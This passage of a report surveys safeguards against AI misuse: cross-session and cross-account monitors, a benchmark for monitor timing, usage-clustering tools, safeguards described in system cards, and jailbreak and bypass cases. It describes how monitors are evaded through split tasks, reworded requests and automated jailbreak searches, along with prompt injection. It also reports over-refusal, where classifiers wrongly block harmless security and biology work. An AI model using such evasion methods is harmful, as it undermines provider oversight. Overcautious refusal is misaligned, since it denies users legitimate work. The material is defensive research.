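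A commenter on the researchers' summary objected that they had ignored cost, since having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the computing bill and few providers would pay that for every request. The commenter also suspected that general models would flag too many borderline requests, and that the study's harmless prompts were too obviously innocent to reveal this. The researchers replied that a smaller model from the same family could do the checking for perhaps 10% extra, but they hadn't tested this.

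Later experiments partly address the objection about cost, because in both Google's and Anthropic's systems a probe handles most of the traffic and a language model is used only for the rest. The objection about false positives is harder to dismiss, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged so many of Google's harmless security questions.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. In content moderation, the best specialised filters now match the best general models. Both catch 93% to 96% of harmful content and rarely flag harmless content, but the specialised systems typically run about five times faster.

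This result may not carry over to biology or cybersecurity. LatchBio's tasks required a guard to identify what a piece of genetic data was for, an ability that ordinary moderation tests don't measure. The more successful filters for dangerous science combine the two approaches, adding narrow training to a model with the broader knowledge needed to interpret requests. Anthropic trains its classifiers from general Claude models, and Quan and colleagues began with a model already trained in biomedicine.

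## Experiments on monitors that follow a task across messages and accounts

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project whose steps each look like ordinary work. This has already happened on a live service. Brown and colleagues recount an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Researchers are therefore testing stateful monitors, which keep evidence from earlier messages, sessions or accounts and use it to judge new activity. The hard part is deciding what to keep, because a provider can't reread everyone's history each time a message arrives.

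### Adding up what one user has obtained

A monitor can remember what the model has supplied instead of what the user said about it. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a monitor of this kind. Experts first break a type of attack into the components it needs. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they contain. The monitor then merges the marks from all of the user's sessions. Suppose an attack needs five components, and the user obtains the first in one session, the third in another, and the first and fifth in a later one:

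(1,0,0,0,0) OR (0,0,1,0,0) OR (1,0,0,0,1) = (1,0,1,0,1)

The user now has three of the five components, and the monitor flags the account if that share reaches the limit set by the provider. Harmless sessions and duplicate components add nothing to the inventory. The monitor does not take the user's stated reasons into account, because they are easy to make up.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test scenarios. One judged each session separately. 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. The inventory caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. The third detector picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, and it caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, as the two detectors that did so differed by about five attacks.

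The inventory did hold up better than the 20-message design when the researchers flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the inventory caught 66% of a sample of 100 attacks. The 20-message design, whose limited space filled up with duplicates, caught 43%.

An inventory can only find attacks that experts have already broken into components. It also never shrinks, so the monitor could wrongly flag ordinary users. Over a year, a web developer may build login pages, write code that sends email and set up hosting, all of which are also parts of a phishing kit. The harmless cases in the test came from public chat logs and failed attacks, so they provide little evidence about how often the monitor would flag that developer. Isak and Dressman also assumed that an attacker stays on one account.

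*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that a capable model can miss attacks spread across sessions even when it is given the entire history. The study simulated attacks against business agents, such as those that handle customer support or manage servers. One set of scenarios buried the attack in other traffic. The other included attacks that Azarafrooz had reworded until no single session gave them away. A judge that saw one session at a time and a model that read the full log in order each lost about half their recall between the first set and the second. The full log fitted comfortably within the model's input limit, so the model failed to connect evidence that it had been given.

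Azarafrooz got better results by keeping only the 50 most telling fragments and showing those to the same model. This was the only method whose recall held up after the rewording. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from one developer, and Azarafrooz presents it as a first look at which designs can work. Still, it suggests that a monitor needs to select its evidence well, even with a longer memory.

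### Linking accounts in real time

An attacker who spreads a project over several accounts defeats any monitor that keeps a separate record for each user. Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for this case. It groups conversations by what they are about, whoever sent them, and handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor, which is a language model that sees only the current conversation, rates the request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
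2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Conversations on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related conversations. If the nearest centre is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. If not, the conversation starts a new cluster.
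4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, ranked by score and with duplicates removed.
5. **Escalate.** If the evidence is strong enough, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

To measure closeness in the third step, the system multiplies the embedding *e* and the cluster's centre *c* number by number and adds up the results:

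similarity = *e*₁*c*₁ + *e*₂*c*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*c*ₙ

This shortcut makes the monitor fast enough for live traffic. If a provider had a million earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, the system would make 2,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations for each new request would take far longer than either, because the work grows with the square of the number of conversations.

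The system escalates when a new request looks suspicious on its own, though not enough to refuse outright, or when earlier conversations in the cluster have built up enough evidence. To measure that evidence, the system adds up the highest few scores in the cluster and checks whether the total passes a limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5 for the top three scores, and conversations from three accounts score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. Individually, these conversations wouldn't raise much concern under a standard monitor, but their scores total 1.65, so the model reads all three.

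Brown and colleagues instruct that model to treat signs from several sessions as stronger evidence than repeated signs within one session. They tell it not to refuse just because a conversation mentions vulnerabilities or bug bounties. They warn that the policy can still block legitimate defensive work.

### How well the cross-account monitor worked

For the test, Brown and colleagues built an automated attacker that solves cybersecurity puzzles by dividing them among separate agents, none of which sees the whole task. A standard monitor caught its attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then hid 50 such attacks in recorded traffic from coding and web agents. The standard and stateful monitors used the same language model, so any difference in their results should come from the stateful monitor's memory.

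| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are perhaps the most useful for a provider. To catch 85% of the attacks, the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful monitor. The stateful monitor also refused sooner. In the slowest cases at 100 to 1, the attacker completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under a standard monitor. About 99% of the traffic had almost no added delay, because the system rarely ran the model that reads across accounts.

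An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. By then the attacker may already have useful results from earlier requests, and may be able to continue from another account. There were also only 50 attacks, so the gap between 55% and 65.8% is about five attacks.

The false-positive rates would be far too high for a large service. The stateful monitor mistakenly refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations in the test, or about 400 of 27,200. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations would see about 147,000 mistaken refusals. Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related content refuses 0.05% of its traffic, about a thirtieth of the monitor's rate. A provider would have to set the monitor to refuse only on much stronger evidence, and the experiment doesn't show how many attacks it would still catch.

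Real misuse is also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage had already narrowed at that rate. The figures in the table can't show how much it narrowed, because the two streams have different false-positive rates. One likely reason is that heavier traffic contains more harmless conversations similar enough to an attack to be grouped with it.

When a monitor combines activity across accounts, a user may be wrongly refused partly because of what strangers did, which can't happen with a monitor of single conversations. For example, staff at a security company who test the same client's systems from separate accounts would produce the pattern the monitor is designed to detect. The harmless traffic in the experiment was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so it probably included few such testers.

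### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests, which a real attacker could not. They found that superficial changes to a request could scatter one project over several neighbouring clusters and delay review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues let the monitor draw on a set of related clusters and ranked the stored evidence so that only the most suspicious items reach the final model.

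The testers also found that the monitor helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, which its designers hadn't expected. It helped because people who find a promising jailbreak tend to try variants of it in new sessions, even after changing accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

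This is encouraging for providers, since jailbreaks are a problem in both biology and cybersecurity. But Brown and colleagues tested only cyber tasks, and they write that "stateful monitoring does not solve distributed cyber misuse". Such monitoring works only if attackers leave related traces, and an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

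The monitor also needs earlier conversations to compare with a new one, and the provider may not have any if the customer has bought zero data retention.

### Flagging harm at the right moment

A monitor that reads an agent's work has to decide whether to intervene and when. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that the usual measures hide how badly monitors do this. The Oxford team assembled about 6,200 traces, each a full record of the interaction between a user, an agent and its tools, and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them.

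The most common overall measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful trace a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three harmful traces score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. The harmful trace scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC compares whole traces, it is the same whether a monitor's score rises at the first message or after the damage is done.

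Pramod and colleagues therefore define a "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful (*E*) and closes when the agent carries out the action that accomplishes the harmful goal (*X*), whoever set that goal. If *t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, then

credit = 1 if *E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X*, and 0 otherwise

In one of their traces, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early, because nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to help.

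The table shows how four of the set-ups, all using the same language model, performed on traces where a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The percentages were measured with the monitor allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
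| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant passages that another model has extracted | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC in this table had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Allowing a margin of four messages before the window raised credit by 14 to 27 percentage points across five set-ups, which means many of the early flags were close.

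Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. Honest users take the same steps for other reasons, so a flag that blocks the agent at that point would interrupt them too. If the flag only sends the conversation for review, an early warning may be useful, and the harm-window score then penalizes it too heavily.

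Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful traces in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most of the language models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces. The researchers count these flags as errors because no harm follows. Yet someone investigating an account would want to know about refused requests, and OpenAI treats repeated attempts as a reason to look more closely.

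Judging actions also helps detect prompt injection attacks, in which an outsider hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the user may be innocent. The monitor that judged the purpose of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on these attacks, barely better than chance, while the version that judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985.

All these figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the thresholds for the timing results on the same data they used for scoring, and fixing them in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 points on average. The results also allow 10% false positives, far more than a large service could tolerate. One language model wrote the agents' side of every trace and simulated the tools. Language models also decided where the split-up attacks first became harmful, and in a check of 40 traces, two models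 chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The start of the window is therefore uncertain, which matters because so many flags miss it by a few messages. Each trace is also a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a monitor can link accounts.

### Finding patterns after the event

The monitors described so far look for kinds of harm that someone has specified. Providers also need to discover misuse they didn't anticipate, so they analyse large numbers of conversations afterwards. Anthropic described an early system for this in December 2024, in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The system was meant to let analysts see how people use Claude without reading their conversations.

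Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. It then groups similar summaries using embeddings and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The analyst sees a map of topics such as "debugging code" and can look for groups that are growing quickly or seem worrying.

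Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to repeat it often.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, because a group with just a few accounts may be what investigators are looking for. Results can be traced to individual accounts, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Clio's strongest privacy claims therefore apply to research on usage, not to safety work.

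The safety version of Clio found a network of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they amounted to coordinated spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It also found accounts reselling access to Claude. In these cases staff reviewed the conversations before acting, because Anthropic did not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

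Clio can also be used to check other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues asked a model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the company's classifiers had flagged it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to likely errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged security-related programming questions, advice on job applications, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation. The comparison gives a provider some evidence about harm the classifiers miss, but the model's ratings can also be wrong, and the method can't detect harm that both systems overlook.

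Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It is therefore much better suited to finding a spam network than to finding one person working towards a biological weapon.

### Reviewing one user's activity

Anthropic uses a companion method to examine individual users in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025, after the company had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a "click farm", which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The user's wider activity might show which, even though a single click can't.

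The system first condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries in one request. It writes a report on the user's overall activity, rates how harmful that activity is, and cites the exchanges that support its conclusion. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model might have cited only the few exchanges that fit its conclusion.

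Anthropic's staff compared a selection of the short summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. The reports on whole users were harder to measure, though Sumers and colleagues say they proved highly reliable in practice. The staff checked reports that had raised concern, which can reveal false alarms but not harmful users whose reports looked harmless.

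The model can also flag dangers that its instructions don't specifically cover, as it once did with attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic had seen by then was a limited amount of advertising spam. Sumers and colleagues were already extending the method to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it would help experts review usage and refine their threat models.

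### What the successor to Clio can count

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies with it, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only summarised results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some results revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. When this happens, Anthropic passes the summarised data to its Safeguards team. It shared most of these findings with the outside groups, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

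These groupings can't measure how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the tool's instructions encourage it to name harmful behaviour clearly, so it flags some harmless conversations. A group's title may reflect its most worrying members more than its typical ones, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. The company recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to estimate frequency, and reading the groups for an idea of what each category contains. The pilot also excluded business and API customers, so even a perfect count would have missed much of the activity that might worry a provider.

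How well the tool protects privacy is in dispute. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of the system and found that its layers of informal protection can leak private details. They argue that the Imperial audit does not rule out such leaks. Anthropic considers an attack that exploits them possible but impractical. It plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group, which would protect people better but hide smaller patterns from outside researchers.

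## What release documents and outside testers say about safeguards in service

Developers use several of these safeguards together in their products, change the mix with almost every release, and describe the current mix in each model's system card. The developer chooses what goes into the card, so it is better evidence of which safeguards are installed than of how well they work. Outside testers provide a partial check, usually with access the developer has arranged.

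### How OpenAI's safeguards grew

In July 2025, OpenAI's filter for ChatGPT agent paired a topic classifier with a reasoning model. The company has since kept and extended this two-stage design.

| Date | Release | What changed in the safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Two-stage filter for biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Automated monitors for cyber misuse |
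| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Cyber safeguards extended to a general-purpose model |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Classifiers that read the model's activations |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A stricter refusal setting for accounts assessed as high risk |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Protections for a specialised model that only approved customers can use |

OpenAI first applied the cyber monitors to a coding model. It warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the monitors might affect legitimate developers and security staff while it adjusted them. A month later, OpenAI extended these safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

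OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship at the time; Terra, which was cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but adapted the safeguards to what each model could do. It introduced activation classifiers on Sol and Terra. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each new model.

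Astra's topic check combines classifiers that use activations with updated versions of the classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier. If any classifier flags a conversation, the conversation goes to the reasoning model. Combining the classifiers improves recall only if they miss different conversations.

The reasoning model also restricts some uses that Astra itself does not refuse. In cybersecurity, it blocks large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities unless the user has vetted access. In biology, it restricts help with some dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses.

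A new model may get safeguards designed for an older one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, later in September. Since they reached only High in cybersecurity, the company gave them the safeguards it had designed for their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) announced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI classifies the model as Critical and initially offers it only to selected, approved customers. The model's safeguards include protections against stolen credentials and monitoring for actions that the user has no authority to take. Both matter more here because someone who takes over an approved account also gains its permissions. High-risk requests from approved customers can still be blocked.

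### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's published recall of 0.838 for ChatGPT agent described the reasoning monitor alone, whereas the company evaluated both stages together for Astra. A combined figure is closer to what a user would face, but it will usually be lower for the same monitor. If the topic classifier passed on 95% of harmful conversations and the monitor caught 84% of those, the two together would catch about 80%. A reader who compared the two kinds of figure could mistake this difference for a decline in performance.

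OpenAI says Astra's reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5's. It built the test set from borderline or plausibly dangerous cases in real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of behaviour it had not seen in use. Subject experts checked the cases. The borderline cases probably make recall look lower than it would be for blatant misuse. The investigators' cases may make it look higher, because they come from people OpenAI had already noticed. Neither set of cases measures how often the monitor misses someone who has never attracted attention.

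OpenAI also keeps its full safeguards report internal because some of the details could help attackers. The company's leadership relied on that report to decide that the safeguards were good enough for release, so readers of the card can follow the outline of the decision but cannot check it.

The published figures for refusal training are more detailed. OpenAI measured them with the surrounding filters switched off.

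| Share of requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use biological requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Harmless biological requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| High-risk biological jailbreaks refused | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
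| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The three GPT-6 models look almost equally safe on severe biological requests, but their resistance to jailbreaks differs. Luna, the cheapest, complied with 26.2% of the high-risk biological jailbreaks, nearly ten times Astra's 2.7%. An attacker who doesn't need Astra's full ability might therefore prefer Luna, if the filters around it let the request through.

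The biological jailbreaks, like the cyber ones, targeted earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused hardly any of them, so its protection against such prompts depended almost entirely on its filters and later account review. To check that the newer models had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

The improvement came with more refusals of harmless biological requests, a drawback for scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of these requests, while Astra refused 2.2% and Luna 4.2%. Training a model against deliberate attacks also doesn't automatically improve how it handles plainly worded requests. In cybersecurity, Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored slightly lower on requests drawn from ordinary chats, 0.970 compared with 0.983.

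### What outside testers found in Astra

SecureBio gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same test with their safeguards on. Of the biological requests that SecureBio had decided in advance a model should refuse, Astra refused 82.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. The share that got through therefore fell by about half, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are harmful. Suppose a service handles a million biological requests, ten of them harmful. At the rates in SecureBio's test, Astra would stop one or two more of the ten than its predecessor and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. The real number of extra refusals is probably lower, because harmless requests in a safety test tend to resemble harmful ones more than ordinary questions do. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that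 the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary widely in risk. Many of Astra's answers to the 17.1% it didn't refuse may therefore be of little use to an attacker.

OpenAI also hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards. OpenAI describes this kind of work as expert teams trying to get past all of its defences at once, as a determined attacker would. The firms could see which stage of the system had blocked an attempt, which an ordinary user can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent.

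OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. One part of the search used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The attacking programs could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards. OpenAI says it added mitigations and continues to test them against adapted attacks. So although the firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is encouraging, it isn't evidence that none existed. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

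Before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tested protections for industrial systems with Dragos, which specialises in securing them. The tests used models that refused fewer cyber requests, and moved from exploring a network to extracting data and tampering with devices. Help Net Security quotes Dragos's chief AI officer as saying that a frontier model on a mock power plant had found two zero-days in engineering software. This is useful evidence of what such a model can do, but it doesn't show how often the protections stopped it.

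### Anthropic's wider margin for error

Anthropic's classifiers now cover cyber misuse as well as biological weapons. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic split one model into two products in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 by how likely they are to be harmful. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which could help attackers or defenders. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin".

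The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak might get a request just past the point where the classifier would normally react, and without a margin that request could already be harmful. When the margin is wide, the first requests to get through are ones Anthropic blocked only out of caution, and an attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than at any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users.

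A block disrupts the user's work less if another model can answer. When Anthropic's new cyber classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A programmer with a harmless question will probably still get a usable answer. But Opus 4.8 also has to handle suspicious requests safely, because it receives the ones blocked on the most closely guarded model.

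The error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for the probes Google added to Gemini come from research data. They don't show how many of real users' harmful requests the deployed probes catch.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the Department of Commerce issued the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

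According to Anthropic, a report by researchers at Amazon led to the order after the government learned of it. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and another developer's Kimi K2.7. An attacker could therefore have got those particular answers elsewhere. But this comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and their technique might have obtained more. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the company had a strong commercial interest in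 getting the controls lifted.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist other techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, although these false alarms are the main drawback of the fix.

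Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they found both versions "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement carries some weight because CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which had issued the order. But it comes from Anthropic's account, which omits the number of attempts, the time spent and what the testers failed to break.

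The government also affected OpenAI's next release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, reports that the company began the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. The card doesn't attribute the request to a jailbreak, so the two cases may have had different causes.

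### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because developers and governments have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks it works for.
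- **Ease of weaponization** depends on how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain because weaker models gave the same answers. A jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on discoverability, but might matter little if it only helped with routine work. Anthropic plans to begin mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws.

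OpenAI's testers instead check first how much help a jailbreak unlocks that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then how much of its ability the model keeps. OpenAI could therefore rate a jailbreak as serious if it unlocked a forbidden task at full ability, while Anthropic would rate its capability gain as low if a free model could do the same task. Under Anthropic's criterion, the same jailbreak also becomes less serious as other models improve, even if the safeguards don't change.

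These differences make it hard to tell whether jailbreaks are getting harder to find. The best evidence of progress comes from Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content. Participants in one bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but attackers found none in about 1,700 hours of later attempts on a newer version. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the model had been publicly available for only about three days by then. OpenAI reports part of its effort in computing hours, which nobody can convert into the time a skilled person would need.

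### Which figures a reader can compare

The figures that developers and testers publish can look alike even when they count different things.

| Published figure | What it counts | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|
| 83.8% for ChatGPT agent | Harmful exchanges that one monitor flagged | OpenAI's deliberately hard test set |
| 82.9% for Astra | Unsuitable biological requests that the protected model refused | SecureBio's test |
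| Over 99% for Fable 5 | Attempts that the new classifier blocked | One technique reported by Amazon |
| 97.0% for a Gemini probe | Long cyberattack prompts that the probe caught | Google's research data |

This table is not good evidence that Anthropic's safeguards are the strongest and OpenAI's the weakest. Fable 5's figure comes from a classifier that Anthropic trained to stop the same technique the test used, while OpenAI chose cases it expected to be hard. The companies also have different rules about what help is permitted, so they might disagree about whether a given answer is a failure. The Frontier Model Forum attributes some of the variation in safeguards to differences in how companies release their models, which attackers they have in mind and how much risk they will accept.

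Comparisons within one company can also mislead. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change, so readers should generally not compare scores from its general safety tests across cards unless they appear in the same table. OpenAI also revises the cards after publication. It added information about API safeguards to its GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 and amended the Astra card on three dates in September. *Deployment safety*, the company's index of these documents, also lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and an addendum to the Astra card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. To find out what protects a particular product, readers have to check which version of the document describes it.

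SecureBio's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol avoids several of these problems because an outside organisation gave both models the same test and reported the requests wrongly refused as well as those wrongly allowed. A similar test across companies would be more informative than another set of figures from each developer. The testers would have to keep the questions private, since a developer that knew them could train its filters to pass.

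## Cyber misuse found on live platforms

Threat intelligence reports, in which providers describe malicious users they found and removed, are the main source on what attackers do with released models and how long providers take to notice. System cards describe how safeguards are supposed to work. Anthropic published a threat intelligence report in September 2026 that covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. It labels each group of attackers with a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

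### How an investigation runs

Anthropic finds malicious cyber accounts partly through automated safeguards and partly through its threat intelligence team's investigations, as Guru, Moix and Klein explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Outsiders can also alert the company to misuse. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that was using Claude.

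Investigators then look for other sessions and accounts that belong to the same people. Shared infrastructure often reveals the connection. In another propaganda case, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account because they ran on the same infrastructure. Cyberattackers leave similar links because their agents need notes to resume a long task. One Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. An investigator who found the same target list in two accounts would have good reason to connect them.

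To identify attackers, investigators compare what they see on their platform with evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) case studies give three examples. In the first, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In the second, OpenAI saw users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. In the third, OpenAI connected a group of Korean-language accounts to known attacks on diplomatic missions because traces from the accounts overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix. Conversations with the model can also help identify attackers. Anthropic identified two members of GTG-10007 as undergraduates in China's Hunan province, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

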